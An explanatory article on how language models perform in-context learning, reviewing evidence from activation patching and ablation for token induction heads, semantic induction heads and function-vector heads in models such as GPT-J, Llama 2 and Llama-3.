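# Abstract in-context learning mechanisms beyond token-level induction heads

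## In-context learning, attention heads and the tests used on them

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a new task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, up →", a capable model continues with "down", although the prompt never names the task. Researchers noted this ability in OpenAI's GPT-2, and it drew wide attention with GPT-3, which could translate, answer questions and do arithmetic from a suitable prompt.

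The weights stay fixed during in-context learning, so whatever the model learns from the examples must be in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer such computations, has produced several accounts of where this information is and what form it takes. The oldest describes attention heads, small components of the network, that find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy the token that followed. Since 2023, researchers have also described heads that carry a vector representing a task, heads that copy the meaning of a word, and heads that respond to a token's role in a pattern. The evidence for these accounts comes mostly from two kinds of experiment, activation patching and ablation.

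### Next-token prediction and the residual stream

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. The same word can be split differently depending on where it appears, so a rule about tokens is not the same as a rule about words. For example, "Ralph" with a space in front may be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph".

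At every position, the model predicts the next token by giving each vocabulary entry a score, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. An entry whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

The models are transformers, a type of network that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out to reverse-engineer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and the model converts each position's final vector into logits. Each layer consists of attention, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position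 separately.

Neither part replaces the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds it on, so the vector at a given position is always a running sum:

x (after layer L) = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer L

This sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing and all layers communicate through it. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, whereas a single head often works in 64 or 128. Many heads can therefore write to separate parts of the stream without interfering. Because each head's output is one term in the sum, researchers can remove it or replace it with another, then run the rest of the model.

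### What one attention head does

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares twelve models, ranging from Pythia 70M, which has 70 million parameters and 48 heads in 6 layers, to Llama 2 7B, which has 1,024 heads in 32 layers.

At every position i a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each the product of xᵢ and a weight matrix. The head compares the query at position i with the key at each position j up to and including i, by taking their dot product. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which add up to 1. Scores of 4, 1 and 1, for instance, become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The head then mixes the values in those proportions, and one more matrix, W_O, maps the mixture back into the residual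 stream:

outputᵢ = W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Queries and keys determine where an attention head attends, and values determine what it moves. Because these are separable, a head can select a position based on one property and move information about another, which token induction depends on.

### The token induction circuit

A token induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. A transformer with a single attention layer cannot do this, because its attention score between two positions depends only on the tokens at those positions, while induction has to select a position by the token just before it. One-layer models copy more crudely, by attending to an earlier token and raising its probability wherever it would be plausible. With two layers, a head in the first can add information about the preceding token to each position, and a head in the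 second can use that information to select the right position.

Given the string "red fox ran red", a model that repeats patterns should predict "fox" next. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head writes there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | nothing useful |
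| 2 | fox | "the token before this one is red" |
| 3 | ran | "the token before this one is fox" |
| 4 | red | "the token before this one is ran" |

In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 4 from the current token, "red". It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 2 matches "red" and the head puts most of its attention there. The value at position 2 carries that position's own token, "fox", so the head's output raises the logit of "fox". Elhage and colleagues describe the key as coming from tokens "shifted one token back". If no match exists, the head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing. The rule holds whatever the tokens are, so researchers often write it as [A][B] … [A] → [B].

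An outside check suggests that this description is nearly right but incomplete. In a comment published alongside *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, reported training similar small two-layer models and replacing the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two tokens in a row added another 10%, leaving roughly a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

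To find such heads in larger models, researchers test behaviour instead of reading weights. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens: it attends to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated, and its output raises that token's logit. Random tokens matter because ordinary knowledge of language is no help in predicting them. Yin and Steinhardt use a score for the attention property alone. They draw 50 random tokens r₁ … r₅₀, repeat them as r′₁ … r′₅₀, and add up the attention that the head pays from each repeated token to the token after its earlier match:

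induction score = Σᵢ A(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), divided by the head's total attention and averaged over 1,000 random sequences

A head that always attends to the right token scores 1, while one that spreads its attention evenly over every token available to it scores about 0.01. The formula contains only attention weights, so a head could score well and still write something other than a copy of the token. Olsson and colleagues therefore measure copying separately. Scores form a continuum, so in practice "induction head" means a head near the top of the ranking, often the top 2%.

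### Two measures that share a name

"In-context learning" has two meanings in this literature, and each has its own yardstick.

*Few-shot accuracy* is the share of correct answers a model gives when the prompt demonstrates a task with a few input-output examples. Yin and Steinhardt use 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks, and each prompt contains ten example pairs followed by a new input. A model that completes 62 of the 100 antonym prompts correctly has a few-shot accuracy of 0.62 on antonyms. In the prompt that opened this section, the answer "down" does not appear in the examples, so a head that only copies earlier tokens could not produce it. In a sentiment task, the labels "positive" and "negative" recur across the examples, so copying can at least provide the candidate answers.

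*Token-loss difference* is how much better a model predicts a late token in a text than an early one. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model gives the correct 50th token a probability of 0.10 and the correct 500th token a probability of 0.15. The losses are 2.30 and 1.90, so the token-loss difference is 0.40 nats. Real measurements average over thousands of texts. Olsson and colleagues found values close to 0.40 nats in trained models of many sizes. They called the quantity the "in-context learning score" and subtracted the early loss from the late one, so a more negative number was better. Yin and Steinhardt proposed the name "token-loss difference" to distinguish it from few-shot accuracy.

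Token-loss difference is a general measure because it needs no choice of tasks, but it does not isolate any particular skill. A novel's 500th token is easier to predict than its 50th partly because the characters' names have already appeared, and a model can use those names without being able to infer "give the opposite" from ten examples. A rise in the measure can also be misleading. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase it. They attribute this to damage to the model's ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens for context to help with.

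### Activation patching

Activation patching means replacing an internal activation with one from a different prompt and observing how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend using two prompts that differ in one controlled respect, because patching can only detect components that deal with that difference. For the sentence "The Colosseum is in", patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, and patching in activations from the Italian version of the sentence locates those that register the language.

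For few-shot prompts a natural contrast is between correct and shuffled answers. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. The clean prompt is "hot → cold, big → small, wet → dry, up →". The model gives "down" a probability of 0.70. The researcher saves the output of one head, H, at the final arrow.
2. The corrupted prompt contains the same words with the answers shuffled: "hot → small, big → dry, wet → cold, up →". The probability of "down" is now 0.05.
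3. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but inserts the saved output in place of the one H would have produced. The probability of "down" rises to 0.44.

Researchers often report the result as the share of the gap that the patch closes, which here is (0.44 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.60. The share can exceed 1 or fall below 0, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, because a patch may overshoot or push the model the wrong way. In the toy case, the result shows that H's output carries something about the antonym task that can change the answer, but not whether the model normally depends on H.

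A successful patch also gives little evidence about where the information originated. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two. Patching the neuron alone restores "Prize", because the neuron's saved value already reflects the information the early head copied.

The choice of output metric can also change the conclusions. Adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore put most trust in the logit difference, the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Accuracy is coarser still, since a component can contribute to the task without changing any answer from wrong to right. They consider accuracy reasonable for confirming a finished hypothesis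 but poor for exploring. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) likewise reports that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt can lead to different interpretations.

A more basic worry is that putting one clean activation into a corrupted run creates a state that the model might never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such unnatural states across a wide range of intervention methods. Many are harmless, but some can activate circuits that are dormant in normal use and so appear to confirm a false hypothesis. Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice, according to the review of earlier work in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

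### Ablation

Ablation removes a head's usual contribution and measures how the model's output changes. In the toy example, ablating H on the clean prompt lowers the probability of "down" from 0.70 to 0.30, which is evidence that the model relies on H. Patching and ablation can give different results, as the table shows with two more invented heads.

| Head | "Down" after patching the head into the corrupted prompt (0.05 without the patch) | "Down" after ablating the head on the clean prompt (0.70 when intact) | Likely reading |
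|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.44 | 0.30 | H can change the answer, and the model relies on it |
| G | 0.40 | 0.68 | G can change the answer, but another head covers for it |
| K | 0.06 | 0.15 | The model needs K, but K achieves nothing alone |

Head G is one input to a circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda compare to an OR gate, where either input is enough. Real models contain backup heads that take over when a researcher disrupts the usual one, though usually only in part. In one set of experiments they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head still looked useful, but much less so than it was. Head K is one input to an AND gate, where both inputs are needed. A result like K's could also occur because removing the head damaged the model in general.

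Removing any large group of attention heads will hurt a model's performance, so a fair test compares removing the heads being studied with removing an equal number of random heads. Yin and Steinhardt include this baseline. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) does too, comparing the removal of the top 2% of induction-like heads in each layer with the removal of as many random ones.

It remains to decide what goes in the head's place. Zero ablation sets its output to zero. Mean ablation inserts the head's average output over a reference set of prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the difference precise by writing a head's output on input x as

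a(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the average and δ(x) is the part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only δ(x). Suppose a head writes 10 in some direction of the residual stream on a typical prompt and 11 on antonym prompts (invented numbers again). Only the extra 1 tells later layers anything about antonyms. Those layers developed in training with the constant 10 always present, and taking it away can derail them even if the head knows nothing about the task. This is the main reason for preferring mean ablation.

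In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024), replacing the outputs of the first layer's heads with their means raised the model's squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, a sign that those outputs hardly depended on the input. In large language models, zero and mean ablation often agree. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6 on a percentage scale with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation, compared with about 6 when five random heads were ablated. Yin and Steinhardt use mean ablation and report that their findings also hold when a head's output is replaced with zeros or with the output of another randomly chosen head.

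Mean ablation can remove task information from a head only if the reference set mixes tasks. If the set contains only antonym prompts, the mean includes whatever the head writes on every antonym prompt, so the "ablated" head still supplies the task. In the toy case, the average would be 11 and ablation would change nothing.

Ablating a head also changes what later heads move and where they attend. Olsson and colleagues isolate the first effect with a pattern-preserving ablation. They record all attention weights in an intact run, then zero the head in a second run while forcing every head to keep its recorded weights. This preserves any influence the ablated head has on where later heads attend. For the heads studied in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), full and pattern-preserving ablation gave similar results.

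### Two questions in dispute

These tools have produced good evidence that token induction heads exist and fair evidence that more abstract heads do. Two disagreements about the abstract heads recur in the literature.

One open question is whether small models lack abstract in-context learning heads or only have weaker versions of them. The best-studied candidates are function-vector (FV) heads, whose outputs contribute strongly to function vectors, which can trigger a task when added to another prompt. Yin and Steinhardt measured very low scores for FV heads in Pythia 70M and suggested that the model may be too small for them to emerge. But they also found very low scores in Llama 2 7B, which is a hundred times larger, so a low score alone doesn't show that size is the obstacle. The score is also continuous and the cut-off is a convention, which makes it hard to tell an absent head from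 a weak one.

Another question is whether abstract heads explain why larger models learn better from examples. Yin and Steinhardt found that the larger the model, the more removing FV heads hurts few-shot accuracy compared with removing induction heads. They found no matching trend in the strength of the FV scores. A bigger drop after ablation shows that a larger model depends more on these heads, but its extra accuracy could still come from something else, such as better knowledge of the words in the task.

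## The case that token copying drives in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads may be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on later tokens than on earlier ones, so their results are only indirect evidence about few-shot accuracy. They also counted loose matches, in which a head completes [A*][B*] … [A] with [B], where A* resembles A and B* resembles B. Their evidence, which they call "preliminary and indirect", comes from 34 models saved repeatedly during training, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

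### An abrupt change in training

In models with two or more layers, token-loss difference jumps early in training. It stays below 0.15 nats until the model has trained on roughly 2.5 billion tokens, reaches about 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and then barely changes. Induction heads form in the same window, and the training loss curve, which otherwise flattens smoothly, has a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, show neither the jump nor the bump.

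The model's predictions on individual tokens also fit this explanation. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel before and after the jump, and found that most of the changes involved repeated text. The model got much better at predicting the final token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", as an induction head would, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

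More than three quarters of the final difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens appears during the jump, but induction heads may not be responsible for all of that share. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the jump may be when a model learns to combine heads from different layers, which would produce induction heads and other multi-head mechanisms together. They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of training for the larger models, so they could show only roughly that the changes happened at the same time. The difference stays flat after the jump, but this doesn't prove that the mechanism stays the same. Prediction of the 50th token keeps improving through training, and keeping the loss on the 500th token 0.4 nats lower may require new mechanisms.

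### Changing the architecture and removing heads

Normally an induction head relies on an earlier head for information about the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that any head could get it directly. They gave each head a trainable number s between 0 and 1, which blends each key with the one before it:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

With these "smeared" keys, one-layer models go through the jump, and two-layer models go through it earlier. This is better evidence than timing alone because making induction easier changed whether and when the jump occurred. It doesn't rule out other mechanisms, since smeared keys would help any head that benefits from knowing the preceding token.

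The strongest evidence comes from ablation. In small models without MLPs, removing heads one at a time showed that almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. The logits in these models are close to a sum of the heads' contributions, so the effect of removing a head is a fair measure of its share. MLPs make this measure less reliable because they can make one head's effect depend on another's. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models, noting that the computation needed for a complete set grows faster than model size.

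They graded each line of argument themselves. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Argument | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and token-loss difference rise together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys shift both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
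| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Examples of loose matching | None | None | Plausibility only |
| Known workings of the circuit | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Similar curves at all sizes | None | None | Analogy |

So the causal case is good for small models, and for large ones it rests mainly on correlation and extrapolation.

### Heads that match loosely

Extrapolation would be easier to accept if the heads in large models could do more than repeat text. Olsson and colleagues found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that pass the usual random-token test for induction heads and also do something more abstract.

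One attention head helps with translation. When the model reads "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen" followed by its French and German versions, the head attends from the later versions to the earlier word whose meaning should come next, moving back and forth where the word order differs. Another head handles lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the first word is a month or a colour, the second is an animal or a fruit, and the number encodes the combination. At each colon, this head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category, even when the words are different.

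The proposed explanation is that the same circuit operates on richer inputs. If earlier layers represent an English word and its French equivalent in a similar way, a head that matches similar representations will match them across languages. Olsson and colleagues could not verify this in a model with MLPs, and hand-picked examples can't show how much of in-context learning works this way. The translation head also copies rather poorly. In random sequences, it scores 0.85 for attending to the right token but only 0.20 for copying it, and on the real sentence it does not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers complete the translation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes word-level translation to a separate kind of head that copies whole words.

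### Token-loss difference barely changes with size

After the jump, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens is about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues tried other pairs of positions, and the models still differed little. With some pairs, the small models did slightly better.

Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens of a text. After that, their loss falls by roughly the same amount as a small model's. Olsson and colleagues note that the same 0.4-nat drop is arguably a greater achievement for a large model, which has already picked up the easy information, but they still find it strange that the drop is nearly constant across model sizes.

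Defenders of the induction account can read these matching curves as a sign that large and small models share a mechanism. But larger models are generally better at few-shot tasks, and token-loss difference hardly changes with size, so it cannot measure that improvement. Even conclusive proof that induction heads produce token-loss difference would not explain few-shot accuracy.

### Evidence from pretrained models

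Later work therefore measured task performance directly. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan et al., 2022) examined OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads, on 14 tasks including common-sense reasoning and question answering. Testing each head by removing it would have taken too much compute, so the paper estimated each head's importance from how sensitive the model's loss was to that head's output. It then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone.

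Bansal and colleagues tested whether the important heads were induction heads by adding up every head's score for induction-like attention and tracking how much of the total survived the pruning. Much of it remained after they removed the least important 20% of heads, and it began to fall steeply only after 40%, so induction-like attention is rare among the heads that matter least. But copying ability fell steadily from the start, which means even unimportant heads can copy. This evidence is correlational, since they never removed the induction heads as a group. They concluded that induction heads contribute to sophisticated in-context learning but are not the only heads that do.

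In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran the missing ablation on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by a similar induction score, then mean-ablated the top 1% (about ten heads in Llama-3-8B) or 3%, using averages from ordinary English text. As a control, they ablated equal numbers of random heads from the same layers.

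Their artificial tasks use the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar". In the letter tasks, "Foo" marks sequences with a pattern, such as X H X H for repetition, V D D D for recursion or X B V B X for centre-embedding, and "Bar" marks random letters. In the word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". Guessing gives about 50%. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was as follows:

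| Task | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads ablated | Random 1% ablated | Top 3% of induction heads ablated | Random 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

These are large effects for so few heads. InternLM2-20B showed the same pattern more mildly. On repetition, for example, ablating the top 1% of heads lowered its score from 88.1 to 73.4, while ablating random heads lowered it only to 86.9. The word pairs are more interesting because the prompt never contained an example from the same category that shared a word with the question in the same place. For "mango shark", it would not include "mango monkey". The model had to match fruit with fruit, which is the loose matching that Olsson and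 colleagues had in mind. But ablating the top 1% barely affected performance on this task.

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much accuracy on ordinary language tasks improved with ten examples rather than none. Ablating 1% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B cut this benefit by 63.8% on a test of whether sentences are subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On sentiment classification, the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. Hate-speech detection was the exception, with no clear difference between ablating induction heads and ablating random ones.

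They also tried to show that the heads work by induction rather than through some other function. They blocked each head's attention to any token that directly followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, instead of ablating the whole head. In Llama-3-8B this usually did about as much damage as full ablation, and in InternLM2-20B it did more. But the block isn't specific to induction. Because the labels follow colons, it stops a head at the final colon from reading the earlier labels, which would impair any head that uses those labels, however it finds them.

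These results are good evidence that heads with high induction scores matter for few-shot classification, but they do not show that copying is all these heads do. A head can have a high induction score on random tokens and also contribute to function vectors, and Crosbie and Shutova did not separate the two roles. They accept that other mechanisms may operate alongside induction.

### Semantic induction heads

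The idea can also include heads that produce a word related to the one they attend to. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that attend to a word such as "pen" and raise the logit of a related word from the same text, such as "writing". Their relation index measures the related word's share of the increase across all earlier tokens whose probability the head raises above average.

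In InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, some heads had an index of nearly 0.3 for the link between a subject and its verb or a verb and its object. The index stayed below 0.1 when an arbitrary word replaced the related one. Each of seven relations between entities, such as "part of" and "used for", had between 5 and 15 such heads. These heads show that attention can do more than copy, but "induction" is a loose term for what they do. The definition doesn't require the head to find an earlier match for the current token, and the model could have learned in training that pens are for writing.

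To connect the heads with in-context learning, Ren and colleagues trained a 20-layer model from scratch and tested it during training. Token-loss difference improved from the start. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the model began to answer in the right format, giving a digit when the examples had digits as labels. It began to give the right digit only after about 4 billion. The relation index of some heads started to rise at around this point, and Ren and colleagues infer that these heads play a crucial role in in-context learning. They ablated nothing, so the inference rests only on timing. The training run is more informative about copying. Some heads' copying scores began to fall just as the model started getting answers right, and Ren and colleagues suggest that direct copying can sometimes lead to wrong predictions.

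### Training models to have stronger induction heads

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, strengthening them might improve it. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* reports a test of this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Some trained only on natural text. For others, the experimenters inserted snippets made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The chance of inserting a snippet before each piece of text fell steadily from 50% to zero over the course of training. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or mixed the two directions. Models of the same size had the same computing budget, so the snippets displaced some natural text.

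In the two smaller models, the snippets produced slightly more induction heads, and these appeared about two or three layers lower in the network. At 1 billion parameters, the effect reversed. The model trained on natural text had higher early peaks and 12 heads with positive scores among those sampled, compared with 6 in the best snippet-trained version. This last result doesn't fit the abstract's claim that the snippets "reliably" increase induction activity.

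Few-shot performance did not improve consistently. Across 14 standard benchmarks, the natural-text models averaged 22.7, 23.6 and 24.2 from smallest to largest, and no snippet version beat them by more than about 0.3 points. Differences are hard to detect when scores are this low. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the smaller models performed about equally well with or without snippets, but the 1-billion-parameter model was clearly better without them.

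Ablating the same heads led to a different conclusion. The table shows the percentage change in average accuracy on the 19 tasks after removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, or an equal number of random heads.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads | Natural text: random heads | Forward snippets: induction heads | Forward snippets: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
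| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

Removing induction heads hurt every model more than removing random ones, which supports the view that these heads matter. It hurt the natural-text models most, probably because the snippets gave the other models several interchangeable heads, so those models relied less on any one of them. Removing random heads improved the smallest model by 17%, which suggests that these figures are noisy.

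The study therefore weakens the idea that more induction means better few-shot learning, but does not refute the idea that some induction is necessary. Even for the first idea, the test is limited. At 1 billion parameters the snippets failed to strengthen the heads, so the result there is little evidence of what stronger heads would do. The snippet-trained models were also worse at predicting ordinary text at every size, and missing some natural text in training may have offset whatever they gained from the snippets.

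### Answers that appear nowhere in the prompt

In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the examples can always supply the correct label. The matched-compute study's 19 tasks include some where the examples cannot supply it, but the average combines these with tasks where the model only has to select a word from the prompt.

Antonyms are harder for the copying account to explain. In "hot → cold, big → small, up →", an induction head at the last arrow would attend to "cold" and "small", and copying either gives the wrong answer. Loose matching lets the account explain the translation example because the prompt already contains "temple" in English and the head only has to bring its meaning forward, but the antonym prompt doesn't contain "down" in any language.

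A defender could reply that the heads pick up something more general from "cold" and "small", perhaps that each is the opposite of the word before it, and that later layers use this to turn "up" into "down". But then the heads are moving information about the task, and the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] no longer determines which word the model produces.

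## The case that models store a task as a vector

In October 2023, two research groups independently reported that a language model can compress the examples in its prompt into a single vector that represents the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) built its vector from the outputs of a few attention heads and called it a function vector. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) took its vector directly from the residual stream. "Task vector" can also mean the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, as in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022).

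Both groups inserted their vector into a prompt with no examples, and the model then often did the task. This result matters most for tasks like antonyms, which are hard to explain as copying. The vector comes from prompts about other words, so it doesn't contain the answer and can only encode what to do with the new word.

### A hint in the residual stream

Todd and colleagues first ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on many antonym prompts and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. They then added this average at the same layer while the model processed a new word with no examples. GPT-J produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

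That average includes everything the model has written at the last position, and only some of it concerns the task. To get a cleaner vector, Todd and colleagues looked for the components that supply the task information. They considered only attention heads because no other components move information between positions.

### Scoring heads and building a function vector

The procedure is a form of activation patching in which the researcher inserts a head's average output over many prompts instead of its output on a single prompt. The example below applies it to the antonym task, using invented probabilities.

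1. The model reads 100 prompts, each with ten correct antonym pairs followed by a new word. For every head h, the researcher records the output aₕ(p) at the last token of each prompt p and takes the mean, āₕ. The prompts end in different words, so the mean keeps what they share and blurs the rest.
2. The researcher takes another prompt, ending in "up →", and shuffles the answers in its examples. The model now gives "down" a probability of 0.05.
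3. The model reads the shuffled prompt again, with the output of head h replaced by āₕ. The probability of "down" rises to 0.12, so the head's effect on this prompt is 0.07.
4. The researcher repeats this for other shuffled prompts and other tasks, always using the average for the task in question. The mean effect is the head's score.
5. The researcher adds up the antonym averages of the highest-scoring heads. The sum is the antonym function vector.
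6. The model reads "up →" with no examples, and the researcher adds the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. If the vector works, the model answers "down".

In symbols, with t for a task, Pₜ for its correct prompts and p̃ for a shuffled prompt:

āₕ(t) = (1/|Pₜ|) Σₚ aₕ(p)

effect(h, p̃) = P(right answer | p̃, output of h set to āₕ(t)) − P(right answer | p̃)

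score(h) = average of effect(h, p̃) over shuffled prompts, then over tasks

vₜ = Σ āₕ(t), summed over the top-scoring heads

new residual stream = old residual stream + vₜ

Todd and colleagues call the score the average indirect effect. Yin and Steinhardt later named it the FV score and used it to identify FV heads. The original version for GPT-J used 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, while Yin and Steinhardt used 100 prompts for each of 37 tasks.

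Shuffling leaves the words and format unchanged, so a head that only encodes that the answers are adjectives should score low. To score high, a head must carry some information about how inputs relate to outputs. Because the score is an average over tasks, it tends to be higher for heads that help with many tasks and could miss one that matters for a single task. But Todd and colleagues found that the top heads were fairly consistent from task to task.

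The best head in GPT-J scored only about 0.053, meaning that its average output restored about five percentage points of probability, so the vector needs several heads. In GPT-J, the benefit of adding more heads began to level off at around ten for most tasks. Todd and colleagues used more heads in larger models.

| Model | Parameters | Attention heads | Heads in the vector | Layer where the vector goes in |
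|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 448 | 10 | 9 of 28 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1,024 | 20 | 11 of 32 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 1,600 | 50 | 14 of 40 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 2,816 | 50 | 15 of 44 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 5,120 | 100 | 26 of 80 |

The heads in the sum come from different layers, but the vector can be added at a single layer because all layers share the residual stream. To check this, Todd and colleagues instead added each head's average output at its own layer. Peak accuracy was about the same on most tasks, but it fell on English-to-French translation and rose on the past-tense task.

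On few-shot prompts, the ten GPT-J heads attend mostly to the example outputs, such as "cold" and "small". A token induction head would attend to the same places, and three of the ten score fairly high on the random-token test for induction (0.49, 0.56 and 0.31). Several others don't behave like induction heads on random tokens. So the two groups overlap, but a head can attend to the earlier answers and pass on information about the task without being a token induction head.

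Causal scoring takes about 200,000 runs of GPT-J to patch each of its 448 heads on 25 prompts for each of 18 tasks. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, propose a faster method. They average a head's attention over a large body of text to predict its output from the tokens present, regardless of order. They then choose the heads whose actual output on task prompts differs most from this prediction, and build the vector from those differences. The vectors worked about as well as those from causal scoring, and choosing the heads took a single forward pass. This is reassuring because the original method selects heads by the kind of effect it later tests, while this one uses a very different criterion.

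### How well function vectors work

Todd and colleagues built more than 40 tasks and concentrated on six: finding antonyms, capitalising words, naming countries' capitals, translating English to French, forming the past tense and forming plurals. They tested the vectors on shuffled prompts and on "zero-shot" prompts, which contain only the new input. The table gives the average accuracy over the six tasks, in per cent.

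| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + vector | No examples | No examples + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These percentages cover only inputs that the model gets right when given ten correct examples, so 57.5% means the vector recovered a little over half of what GPT-J could do with real examples. Including the other inputs made little difference to the vector's effect.

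The vectors did better on shuffled prompts because those prompts still show the format and the kind of answer wanted. If every output is a French word, the model can use that pattern to answer in French even when the pairs don't match. With no examples, the vector has to provide the format and kind of answer too, which makes zero-shot accuracy the harder test.

Results varied widely by task. With no examples, GPT-J plus the vector scored 83.2% on capitals, 48.2% on antonyms and 19.7% on the past tense. Across 34 other tasks, the average score with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on putting a first letter in lower case, naming an athlete's sport, giving a synonym or judging sentiment.

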